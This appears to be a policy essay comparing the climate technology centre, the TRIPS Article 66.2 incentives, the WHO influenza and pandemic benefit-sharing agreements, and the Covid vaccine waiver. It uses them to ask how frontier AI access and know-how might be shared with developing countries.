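The same dispute would arise over AI. Suppose a cloud company gives a health ministry computing time that has a list price of $10 million and costs $3 million to supply. The donor would want to report $10 million. The ministry might say it received $1 million of value, because it had the staff to use only a tenth of the time. The parties to an agreement would have to choose among these measures before anyone made a pledge.

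At COP29, the 2024 annual conference of the parties, governments set the next finance goal, under which developed countries would "take the lead" in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. This is part of a looser call on everyone to raise $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Developing countries may contribute voluntarily without changing their status. Moments after the chair declared the decision adopted, India objected that the sum was far too small. COP30, held in Belém in 2025, added a call to triple climate adaptation finance by 2035.

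COP31 in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without its planned political "pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Many developing countries complained about slow progress on finance and the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on the EU. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries on these questions. It also reports that the parties adopted seven decisions on technology. The most important settled which organisation will run the convention's technology centre.

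### The convention's technology bodies

The parties created that centre in 2010 as one half of the Technology Mechanism. The other half is the Technology Executive Committee, a group of experts that studies policy and advises governments. The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) has a small secretariat in Copenhagen that takes requests from developing countries and hires members of a network of about 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations to answer them. Neither body owns any technology or can order an owner to share it. They have also struggled to produce much together. CTCN's *Monitoring and evaluation report on the implementation of joint activities* (2026) records no joint policy recommendations so far, against a target of five by 2027.

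A request begins with the national designated entity, the office each government appoints to deal with the Centre. This office collects ideas from ministries, universities or businesses and submits a request that fits the country's climate plans. The Centre checks the request against its criteria and agrees a response plan with the country. Network members then bid for the work, and the winner carries it out and files a closing report. Some projects also end with a draft proposal the country can take to a bank or a climate fund. The Centre's board recently raised the limit for a single request from $250,000 to $300,000, according to CTCN's operating plan for 2026. The plan sets aside $5.4 million for 30 projects, or about $180,000 each.

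That money mostly buys expertise. Recent projects produced a plan for green hydrogen in Cambodia, a drought-forecasting tool in Ecuador and a trial of waste-derived fuel in Algeria's cement industry. By August 2026, as CTCN (2026) states in its draft annual report, 117 countries had sent in 536 requests. Some 74 had dropped out because countries withdrew them or they failed to meet the criteria. The rest stood as follows:

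| Stage | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 170 | 37% |
| Under way | 81 | 17% |
| In design | 128 | 28% |
| Under review | 83 | 18% |

UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026) puts the Centre's completion rate at about 30 requests a year. At that rate, the 292 unfinished requests would take nearly ten years. The Centre completed only 18 in the year to September 2026, partly because one programme had ended and another was just starting.

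How fast the Centre can work depends on its funding. Since it opened in 2014 it has secured $134.93 million, about a thousandth of the climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024 alone. It expects to spend $9.7 million in 2026. Most contributions are voluntary, and many are tied to particular programmes. The Centre forecasts that in 2027 it will be $2.3 million short of the untied money it needs for planned projects.

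UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review* (2026), by the consultants Ernst & Young, assesses the years 2021 to 2025 more fully. National offices and local beneficiaries both rated their satisfaction with the Centre's help at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and in 2025 its projects contributed to 68 policies, plans and laws, against a target of 10. The consultants also found that the Centre used its small budget efficiently. But slow procurement and staff shortages delayed projects, and some were no longer relevant by the time they started. The Centre seldom checks what happened after a project ended, so the satisfaction scores reflect the quality of the service more than its effects. The number of projects is also uncertain, because the review reports 147 completed in those five years, which leaves implausibly few of the Centre's 170 for all its other years. The two sources probably count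 projects differently.

The weakest step is moving from advice to equipment. The review found that the Centre's "matchmaking" between countries and technology suppliers or funders often went no further than an introduction. CTCN (2026) told its board that the 29 projects completed in 2025 had led to proposals worth $31.56 million but only $52,531 in follow-on funding commitments. Funders take time to decide, and there have been larger successes. In March 2026 the Green Climate Fund, the convention's main fund, approved a $96.6 million lending scheme for farmers in Kenya that the Centre had helped to design. Such cases are rare because the Centre has no claim on the Fund's money and the two work to different timetables and criteria.

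COP30 extended the Centre's life to 2041. Its revised functions, which UNFCCC listed in the call for a host, include finding funders for the technologies countries need and measuring the long-term results of its help. The parties agreed in June 2026 that UNEP would stay on as host, which IISD's *Progress Hard to Find at 2026 Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2026) calls a "bright spot" of that meeting. They found it harder to agree on who should pay. A June draft of the decision, UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), contained two rival texts. One would spread the cost over public, private and charitable sources, while the other singled out developed countries but only "invites" them to provide adequate and predictable money.

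### UNCTAD's plan for an AI centre

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has proposed copying this arrangement for AI. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) calls for an AI centre and network that would give developing countries technical assistance, build their skills and help transfer technology. The centre could build on existing bodies, such as a research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO, the UN's educational agency. UNCTAD separately suggests a joint facility for shared computing power, modelled on CERN.

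The health ministry that wants a model for its rural clinics, for example, would apply to such a centre through a national office. The centre might then hire a university to compare models in the local languages, estimate the running costs, draft rules for patient records and train some of the staff. This would help a ministry with no engineers of its own and could prevent an expensive mistake. It addresses absorptive capacity, the ability to take up outside technology and use it well, which chips and discounts do not supply.

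The ministry would still have to pay for the model. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the climate network's $300,000 limit would cover only ten chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. If an AI centre had no fund, or no standing agreement with firms to supply access, its clients would probably end up like many of the network's, with a good plan but nobody to finance it.

Delay would also do more damage with AI, because a comparison of models is out of date within months and prices change just as fast, whereas a plan for green hydrogen may be sound for several years. An AI centre would need ready-made advice for common requests and contracts with experts signed in advance. UNIDO and its partner proposed something like this in their unsuccessful bid to host the climate centre, with prepared packages for recurring requests and a quick advisory service for urgent ones. The panel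 saw little evidence that they had achieved such speed in comparable work.

The climate centre has begun to work on AI. In September 2026 it trained officials from small island states in using AI to manage energy systems, at a forum it organised with partners including Google DeepMind. Frontier firms may find such help easy to give, since it costs them little and introduces future customers to their products. An AI centre that depended on these firms would therefore need advisers who were allowed to recommend a competitor's model or a free one.

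## The patent treaty: rich states must encourage their firms to share

The climate treaties ask governments to promote the transfer of technology that mostly belongs to companies. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a rule aimed more directly at those companies in its TRIPS Agreement, which took effect in 1995 and sets the minimum protection that members must give to patents, copyright, trade secrets and other intellectual property. Bangladesh, negotiating for the least-developed countries, asked for a temporary exemption from these rules, technical help and better access to technology. According to *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018), a paper by two WTO officials, the group got most of what it wanted. Brazil did not get the duty it wanted to place on patent owners to help transfer technology through more favourable licences.

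### The state owes an incentive and the firm decides

Under Article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to least-developed members. The aim is to help those countries build "a sound and viable technological base". The word "shall" makes the duty binding, and the duty has no end date. But as Watal and Caminero point out, the article does not require a state to transfer any technology or to ensure that anyone else does.

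Suppose a rich state offers a tax credit to any company that trains engineers in a least-developed country, and a software firm uses it to train engineers in Zambia. Malawi's health ministry, which wanted the same training, has no claim against the firm or the state. Even if no company takes the credit, the state can still argue that it met its duty by offering an incentive. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, mentions a stricter reading that also requires the incentives to work. No WTO ruling has settled the point.

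The WTO has no list of developed countries, so members decide their own status, although others can challenge it. China calls itself a developing country and therefore has no duty under Article 66.2. The recipients are the WTO members on the UN's list of least-developed countries. The article covers technology of any kind, so an American tax credit for sharing AI with these countries would already count towards meeting the United States' duty.

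Least-developed countries have some leverage, because rich states want them to protect intellectual property. Moon argues that if these countries do not receive technology, they have little reason to apply rules that may hold back their development. In practice they have hardly had to apply them, because WTO members have repeatedly extended their exemption from most of TRIPS, now until 1 July 2034 (IISD, *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs*). This weakens the complaint that the poorest countries accepted these rules in return for technology they never received. Their leverage is also limited, because their markets are small and rich states have managed without their compliance for three decades.

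### What governments report

Nobody monitored the duty at first. Haiti asked in 1998 how developed members were carrying it out, and a few reports followed. In February 2003, after pressure from Zambia in particular, the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, adopted a decision requiring developed members to submit a detailed report every third year and updates in the years between. The reports must describe the incentives, the laws or policies behind them, the agencies in charge and the firms that can apply. They must also include any available information on how the incentives work in practice, such as which technology reached which country and on what terms.

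The terms of transfers matter most to recipients and are the easiest item to leave blank. During the negotiations, the European Community said it could not supply them. No public list of licences existed, much know-how moved informally or within a single company, and firms treated a lot of the information as confidential.

Watal and Caminero counted 239 reports for 2003 to 2016. If every developed member had reported every year, including each EU country separately, there would have been 490. However, a country may have offered incentives without reporting them, and the EU also reports jointly. The reported programmes ranged from support for a jam and fruit juice producer in Senegal to support for elections in Zambia. The number of programmes has not been a problem recently. The WTO (2023) counted more than 754 in the reports for 2018 to 2020.

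Moon tried to find out whether the duty had changed what governments did. She could not measure how much technology had moved, so she looked for signs of good-faith compliance, such as regular reports and programmes aimed at the countries the duty is meant to help. She read all 56 reports from 1999 to 2007, about 830 pages, and classified each programme by its target, by whether it was technical and by whether it transferred any skills, knowledge or equipment.

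| Programmes reported, 1999–2007 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 292 | 100% |
| Aimed at least-developed WTO members | 90 | 31% |
| Aimed at those members and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |

Her definition was broad enough to include scholarships in technical fields, training in patent law and even support for primary schools, so a stricter one would have left fewer than 64. One programme that missed the target was a Spanish patent database for Latin America, where none of the WTO's least-developed members spoke Spanish. Ireland reported that it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden linked a particular programme directly to Article 66.2.

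These counts cannot show what governments would have done without the article. Most of the activities looked like ordinary aid, and the reports gave funding figures for only half of them. Moon's update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual. A newer legal study, *Rethinking the incentive-based approach to technology transfer in Article 66.2* (2024), covers reports up to 2020 and concludes that the article has remained ineffective. It attributes this to donors' complete discretion over what to offer, and proposes replacing incentives with a financial mechanism in which recipients help decide what they need, which is roughly how the ozone treaty's fund already works.

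### What counts as a transfer, and as an incentive

TRIPS defines neither "technology transfer" nor "incentives", so each donor has chosen its own meaning. New Zealand counts equipment, skills, designs and links between producers. Japan counts training for patent officials, on the grounds that stronger patent protection encourages companies to bring in technology. Least-developed members object that a separate article of TRIPS already requires this kind of technical assistance, so donors are counting the same training toward two duties.

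The LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018) makes the recipients' wider complaint that many reported programmes still went to countries outside the group, and that those that did reach its members did not transfer technology. The group asked the Council to limit reports to incentives for least-developed countries and to agree on what counts as an incentive to a company. Some donors had answered that governments can hardly ensure transfer when private contracts and rights govern the technology. A legal commentary, JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021), accepts that it may be difficult to compel a state to transfer technology it does not control.

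Article 66.2 requires governments to offer incentives, which they control. The donors' reply would be a good answer if the article required results. The G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least-developed countries, has drawn up a list of example incentives. According to the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), it includes tax exemptions, risk insurance, licences for technology that governments paid to develop, and extra points in public tenders for bidders with a plan to transfer technology. The list would create no new obligations, but the WTO's General Council reached no decision on it in December 2025, and the TRIPS Council was still discussing it the following April, according to the SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*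 (2026). The General Council first asked for work on such a list in October 2000. The recipients caused some of the delay, since they did not submit a version until 2018.

The EU made another fair point for donors in 2003, when it told the Council that private companies hold most technology and that firms in poor countries often lack the expertise to find a supplier or adapt what they buy. Recipients have also given little feedback, and by late 2017 none had presented the Council with an assessment of whether a reported programme had worked. Their delegations in Geneva are small and the reports are long, but without such assessments donors can keep listing whatever they already do. At the latest review, in November 2026, donors described programmes on cybersecurity, fish farming and digital health records, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small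 business IP assistance* (2026). The WTO's staff also presented a new tool for searching the reports.

### Covid vaccines: permission to copy

During the pandemic, developing countries tried to remove the legal barriers to copying technology that firms would not share. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending WTO protection for patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets on Covid products. The EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted, and in June 2022 ministers adopted a much narrower compromise. It covered vaccines but not tests or treatments, and it dealt mainly with patents.

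WTO rules let a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows a manufacturer to use a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. Normally, most of the output must be sold in the home market. The WTO's 2022 decision lifted that limit for five years, so that a developing country could license a factory to make Covid vaccines and export all of them to other developing countries.

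No country appears to have made a vaccine this way. By June 2022 the world had more doses than it could use, and the Serum Institute of India had stopped making its main Covid vaccine six months earlier for lack of orders. At the November 2026 meeting, some WTO members still called the decision late and narrow, and one blamed bureaucratic burdens for its limited use. Others argued that strong patents had made it possible to develop vaccines quickly and that voluntary licences were better. Because demand had already collapsed, the decision's failure is weak evidence of what an earlier and broader one might have done.

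A World Health Organization (WHO) programme provides better evidence. In June 2021 the WHO chose a group of South African institutions to learn how to make mRNA vaccines and teach other manufacturers. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would develop the process. The WHO wanted Moderna, or Pfizer and BioNTech, to share the processes behind their leading mRNA vaccines, but the companies declined.

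Patents were not the immediate obstacle, because Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic. Afrigen's scientists chose to copy Moderna's vaccine, using published research and a genetic sequence that Stanford researchers had read from leftover doses. By early 2022 they had made it in laboratory quantities. Producing it in bulk, at a consistent quality and with the evidence that regulators require, took much longer. Afrigen had hoped to begin human trials in late 2022 but missed that date. The programme then focused increasingly on other diseases, such as tuberculosis, and on training about 15 partner manufacturers, most of them in other countries.

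By contrast, Moderna's Swiss contractor, Lonza, produced its first batches in July 2020, about two months after the companies announced their agreement. Lonza was far larger and more experienced than Afrigen, so Moderna's help cannot explain the whole difference. But Lonza also had the full process and access to people who had already made it work.

The vaccine makers argued in 2021 that their engineers were fully occupied and that new factories would compete for scarce ingredients. These reasons were serious during the shortage but much weaker a year later. The companies also had a commercial reason to refuse to share their technology, because a company that can make one mRNA vaccine can use the same methods to develop others.

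A patent waiver would not have given Afrigen most of what it lacked. A patent describes an invention, but a manufacturer also needs the detailed recipe, tests that catch bad batches, reliable suppliers and experienced staff. Suspending trade-secret protection, as India and South Africa proposed, would have let governments stop punishing people who obtained a secret, but it would not have made the owner reveal it or send anyone to explain it. The US government had a stronger option because it put nearly $1 billion into developing Moderna's vaccine. It could have required the company to teach other manufacturers as a condition of the money, but it did not.

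### Secrets, staff and compute in AI

Patents matter even less in AI than they did for vaccines. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, but it published the method in 2017, and competitors have built on it ever since. A recipient state therefore hardly needs the permission that a patent waiver would give it.

| What a producer needs | Did the 2022 decision supply it? | Nearest equivalent in AI |
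|---|---|---|
| Right to use patented inventions | Yes | Right to use patented methods |
| Recipe and quality tests | No | Training methods, data and safety tests |
| Experienced staff | No | Engineers who have trained large models |
| Factory and materials | No | Chips, data centres and electricity |

AI is easier to share than a vaccine process in one respect, because a firm can copy a model's weights in hours. The copy could be enough for a health ministry that only wants a tool for its clinics, but it would not enable the country to train the next model. Chinese developers who publish weights often describe their training methods too, though they rarely release the full training data.

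A government that wanted its firms to share know-how could pay for their engineers to work with a recipient's staff, or give firms that share know-how preference in government contracts. The wording of Article 66.2 would also let it take credit for much less, such as a free chatbot that a company already offers worldwide.

Suppose a frontier state offers its firms a 30% tax credit on AI services they donate to clinics in least-developed countries, and one firm already donates $10 million worth a year. The firm can claim $3 million without donating any more, and the state can report a new incentive. If the credit applies only to donations above last year's level, the firm has to donate another $10 million worth to earn the same $3 million. The second version requires an agreed baseline and a fair way to value the services. The firm could still refuse to donate more, and it would still choose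 which clinics to help.

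## The influenza and pandemic agreements: firms give in return for access to pathogens

In early 2007 Indonesia refused to send any more samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization. The virus rarely infected people, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and Indonesia had recorded more deaths than any other country. Scientists feared it would start spreading easily between people and cause a pandemic. They needed recent samples to prepare a vaccine, so Indonesia, a developing country, had something foreign companies could not easily get elsewhere.

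For decades, laboratories around the world had sent influenza viruses to WHO's network for free, and the network had passed them on to vaccine makers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Her country had supplied the virus but could not afford the vaccine. In a pandemic it might not have been able to buy any, because richer countries had already reserved much of the world's production. Critics replied, correctly, that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could then track how the virus was changing, but this danger also gave Indonesia leverage.

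WHO's members negotiated for four years. Meanwhile, the minister's fear came true in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine and donated doses reached poorer countries months late. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted new rules.

### From a sample to a contract

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu. Member states commit to sharing viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". The framework is a resolution, not a treaty, so most of its provisions for governments use the word "should". Its legal force comes from contracts between WHO and companies.

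Suppose a hospital in Indonesia finds a patient with H5N1. The national influenza centre, a laboratory the government has designated, should quickly send a sample to a specialised WHO laboratory of its choice. By sending the sample, the government consents to the network passing the virus on to others under agreed conditions. The specialised laboratory studies the virus and reports back to Indonesia. It may also prepare a candidate vaccine virus, a modified strain that manufacturers can grow in bulk. Manufacturers can request this strain on equal terms, and laboratories in Indonesia and other member states can have it at the same time. A public online register records each transfer.

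Anyone outside the network who receives this material must sign a legally binding contract with WHO, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, but companies choose what to give from a set list. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must pick at least two of six options. It can donate about 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve about 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can donate or reserve antiviral drugs in the same way. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, for a fair royalty or for none. Makers of other products, such as test kits, pick one option from a similar list, and universities only have to consider giving something.

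The menu of options made it easier for very different companies to sign. It also let them avoid the ones that manufacturers in developing countries would most want. A vaccine maker can fulfil its contract by donating some doses and reserving others, without teaching anyone how to make them.

WHO signed the first contract with a vaccine maker in October 2012. An independent review for WHO found that by September 2016 only four of 32 vaccine manufacturers had signed. But WHO had started with the largest, and the four included GlaxoSmithKline, Sanofi Pasteur and the Serum Institute of India. The review estimated that the four would donate or reserve 350 million doses in a pandemic, or 7% to 10% of world production capacity.

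WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* now lists 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with research institutions. Twenty-nine of the research institutions offered something in return, although they did not have to. *15 years of PIP implementation* estimates that WHO has secured about 11% of future vaccine production. The newer contracts therefore seem to have added only a little to that share, though the two estimates may measure capacity differently.

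Some companies accepted virus samples and then delayed signing or offered too little. In 2015 the framework's advisory group recommended that WHO increase the pressure in steps, starting with reminders and then approaching the company's government and senior managers. This helped in talks with two manufacturers. WHO would cut off a company's access to viruses only as a last resort, because that might leave the world with less vaccine and harm the people WHO wants to protect.

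The contracts also depend on governments. A firm may have sold its whole output to its own government, which would then have to release a tenth of it for WHO. Governments may also ban exports in an emergency. India halted most exports of Covid vaccines in spring 2021, and the Serum Institute could not deliver doses it had promised to poorer countries. The 2016 review recommended that states with vaccine factories commit in advance to allowing the export of WHO's doses. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so these contracts have not yet been tested in one.

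### How the companies divide a $28 million bill

Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs or tests and use WHO's laboratory network must also pay cash, together covering half of the network's running costs each year. These costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe about $28 million a year. The framework required a transparent and fair division that reflected each company's "nature and capacities", but it left the formula to WHO and its advisers, in collaboration with industry. IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) covers a meeting about the formula. According to the 2016 review, involving the companies had made them more willing to pay.

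As the review describes the formula, each company puts itself in one of 23 bands according to its average annual sales of influenza products. Each band has a weight. WHO multiplies the total bill by the company's weight and divides the result by the sum of all the companies' weights. The following example uses invented weights:

| Company | Weight | Bill if three companies pay | Bill if four companies pay |
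|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | $21 million | $15 million |
| B | 4 | $5.6 million | $4 million |
| C | 1 | $1.4 million | $1 million |
| D | 8 | – | $8 million |
| Total | 28 | $28 million | $28 million |

When company D joins, the others' bills fall by more than a quarter, so companies that pay have a reason to identify those that do not. But under the formula, a company's bill can also change when its own sales have not, and companies complained that this made budgeting difficult. WHO cannot send any invoices until it has enough information from all the payers.

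The review gives the results for the first four years, as they stood in March 2016:

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations contacted | 163 | 194 | 250 | 256 |
| Replies | 43 | 89 | 102 | 90 |
| Payers identified | 24 | 32 | 42 | 39 |
| Money received | $18.1 million | $27.5 million | $27.0 million | $18.8 million |

WHO had collected 96% of the money due for 2013 and 2014. By July 2016, 30 of the 32 companies identified for 2013 and 38 of the 42 for 2014 had paid. The figure for 2015 is low mostly because one large payment arrived late.

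This is a good record for a payment that is not legally binding. If a company does not pay, WHO can only negotiate or embarrass it publicly. But the payment rates cover only the companies that WHO identified as payers, and fewer than half of the organisations it contacted replied. Many of those that did not reply probably owed nothing, though some companies and campaigners suspected that some who should pay were not paying. Some makers of diagnostic tests complained that they had to pay every year even though they rarely used the network.

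The total has proved harder to adjust than the shares. Under the framework it should change with the network's costs, which a 2016 survey estimated at about $122 million. The companies' half would be $61 million. The estimate is rough, since only 19 laboratories supplied complete figures, but it suggests the companies were paying less than a quarter of the cost. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still gives the annual sum as $28 million.

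In 2016, up to a tenth of the money went to the framework's secretariat. WHO put 70% of the rest into preparing countries for a pandemic and 30% into a reserve to spend when one begins. Huvos writes in *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that 86 countries have received support over 15 years. She calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind in public health.

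### The Pandemic Agreement and its 20% target

The influenza framework did not apply to the coronavirus that caused Covid. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens. Under Article 12 (WHO, 2025), each "participating manufacturer" would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the company would give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests, "targeting 20%" of its real-time production. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility on the reserved share depending on the company's nature and capacity.

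For a factory that makes 50 million doses a month, this would mean at least 5 million free doses and a target of 5 million more for WHO to buy. WHO would distribute them according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. Poorer countries would be much better off than during Covid, when they waited behind richer buyers. But Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so developing countries would still have to buy many of their doses elsewhere.

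Negotiators settled technology transfer last. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a Geneva newsletter, describes a final session of more than 24 hours in which some countries insisted that transfer be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger duties. The resulting Article 11 requires each party to "promote and otherwise facilitate or incentivize" transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". A company can therefore refuse, as it can under the WTO's patent agreement.

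Governments have somewhat firmer duties over technology they own or pay for. They must take measures to license their own health technologies more widely, where feasible, and to publish the terms of relevant licences. They must adopt policies on attaching access conditions to research grants, and these conditions could include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Article 11 also requires governments to promote transfers to regional or global hubs, which suits the mRNA programme that WHO runs with the Medicines Patent Pool (2025).

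The treaty would put little pressure on a government that neglects these duties. The parties plan a "non-punitive" body that can make only non-binding recommendations, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The contracts would bind companies more firmly, and could include companies whose governments stay outside the treaty. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but an American vaccine maker could still sign a contract with the organisation. The US government could, however, stop the doses from leaving the country.

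The pandemic agreement is not in force. Governments cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex with the detailed rules for sharing pathogens and benefits. The agreement then takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. All parts of the sharing system must start at the same time, so countries would not have to share pathogens under it before the benefit rules applied.

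### What divides the parties over the annex

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 but missed the May 2026 deadline for submitting it to the Assembly. After two more weeks of talks in November 2026, they confirmed they were aiming for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the disagreements, relying largely on delegates who spoke to the Third World Network. By September the parties were moving towards defining the pathogens covered through both a list and a set of criteria for new ones. But most developed countries wanted the definition to use "including", which would allow it to cover other pathogens too. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of", so that everyone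 would know which pathogens bring obligations.

A larger dispute concerns when the benefits begin. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines or other products at that stage. The agreement requires only that the annex include "options" for such emergencies. A delegate from a developing country said governments could not accept a duty to share pathogens early unless companies also had to share benefits early. This demand is reasonable because an outbreak may kill many people in the country that reports it without ever becoming a pandemic.

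The parties also disagree about how quickly governments should report pathogens. Many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and then to share samples and genetic data on request. The European Union worries that a government might otherwise keep a pathogen secret because it poses no immediate threat. Other countries answer that researchers may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one, and they want to assess the risk before notifying anyone. The parties have also not agreed that sharing will be a legal duty.

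These points reflect a disagreement about control. The African group has proposed a "federated model" in which samples and genetic data would always stay with the country or region that collected them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). To use them, a manufacturer would sign a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Countries would keep more control than they have under the influenza framework, where they consent to onward transfer when they send a sample.

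### Benefits at the point of sale

Some people who want companies to share more doubt that making access to pathogens conditional is the right way to achieve this. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing note for Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines, argues against relying on it. Love points out that other sources may supply the same pathogen and that countries that share it do not do so exclusively. Tracking each use of a sample or sequence may also be technically impractical. He also argues that restrictions on information slow the scientific cooperation that produces vaccines.

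The history of Covid vaccines supports him. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from that sequence within days, without needing a sample. If companies had owed benefits only for material from a WHO system, Moderna could have said it owed nothing. The influenza framework has a similar gap, because its definition of the materials that trigger a contract covers physical samples and genetic material but not sequence data.

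Love proposes to enforce benefit sharing when governments authorise and buy pandemic products. A government could, for instance, require proof of a contract with WHO before its regulator approved a vaccine. Every manufacturer that wanted to sell there would owe the same share, wherever it had obtained the pathogen's genetic sequence, so nobody would need to trace the data.

Defenders of the link responded at the November talks. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, distinguished a sequence's "availability somewhere" from timely, lawful and traceable access. It argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return. Algeria, speaking for the African group, warned that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who provide the material. Love asks what would make companies pay, while Pakistan and Algeria also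 ask what would make governments report an outbreak. Indonesia's refusal shows that this concern is realistic.

The influenza contracts also provide some evidence for the link, since 15 manufacturers of vaccines and antivirals have signed them. But influenza is a favourable case, because its vaccine makers depend on WHO's network every year for new strains and laboratory supplies, which gives them reason to stay on good terms with it. A company that makes one vaccine from a published sequence would have much less reason to do so.

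Love's proposal depends on a different group of countries, those that buy most of the vaccine. A vaccine maker would give up a great deal to sell in the United States or the European Union, but it could ignore a small, poor market. The governments of the large markets would therefore have to use their power for the benefit of others, and several of them have resisted stronger duties in the talks. They would also find it very hard to refuse an effective vaccine during a pandemic. They could make their threat to refuse more credible by requiring companies to sign beforehand, or they could withhold part of the purchase price from those that do not sign. Love objects to depending exclusively on tracing pathogens, so governments could keep a traceable system for sharing them and still require every seller to sign.

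### What recipients could offer AI developers

The contracts with companies are probably the easiest part of these agreements to copy for AI. An international body could offer frontier firms a standard contract with a menu of commitments, such as discounted access to models, computing time or training by the firm's engineers. Firms could also pay into a fund, with contributions set by bands of AI revenue, like the sales bands for influenza products. Given a free choice from the menu, most firms would presumably offer accounts and discounts, the cheapest options. If the contract is meant to help countries build their own systems, it would have to require at least one commitment that does so.

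The timing would differ, however, because WHO needs most of the promised vaccine only in an emergency, whereas a health ministry that runs its clinics with an AI model needs access every day. A firm would therefore bear the cost of an AI contract from the start, and would want something substantial in return. Indonesia could offer a virus that companies needed. The ministry has nothing as scarce, but it could offer data or its business, and other parts of its government might offer energy and land or promise restraint.

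Data are the closest equivalent to a pathogen. Recordings of nurses and patients speaking a local language would help a developer build a model that works in the ministry's clinics. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which African researchers drafted, allows people in developing countries to use a dataset freely and expects users in richer countries to give something back. But as with a genetic sequence, the ministry cannot take data back once a developer has a copy, and it would struggle to prove that a model had learned from them. Developers can also collect speech and text online.

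The ministry would keep more leverage if the data never left its control. The African group similarly wants to keep pathogen data in national or regional hands. The ministry could let a firm test each new model on medical records inside the ministry's own system, in return for cheap access to the model. The deal would need to protect patients, because the ministry would be trading access to their records.

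By Love's argument, access to customers may give governments better leverage. A government could require firms to sign a benefit-sharing contract before selling AI to public bodies, or to anyone in the country, and would not have to trace any data. Firms clearly value some developing markets, since OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in November 2025. A small country acting alone would have much less influence, and its people would lose the service if the firm left. Several countries could set the same condition together, perhaps through the African Union. Public purchasing would be the easiest place to start, because governments cannot easily keep people from using a foreign website, and a freely downloadable model may have no seller to sign a contract.

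Frontier states might also retaliate on behalf of their firms. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country much poorer than Canada would find it hard to insist on free computing time under similar pressure.

Nobody can copy energy or sites for data centres. A firm needs power for as long as its chips run, so the host keeps some leverage after the deal is signed. A government could ask for a share of the computing capacity, as WHO asks for a share of vaccine production. If each chip and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 50,000 chips. A tenth of the capacity would give the host the use of 5,000 chips, far more than most aid programmes could buy.

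Few of the poorest countries could make this offer, because many lack enough electricity for their own people. Firms can also make possible hosts compete for a data centre before they build it. Once it is built, the host has the stronger bargaining position because the firm cannot move the building, and a firm that expects new demands may invest elsewhere. A contract that fixed the host's share for the life of the data centre would reassure both sides.

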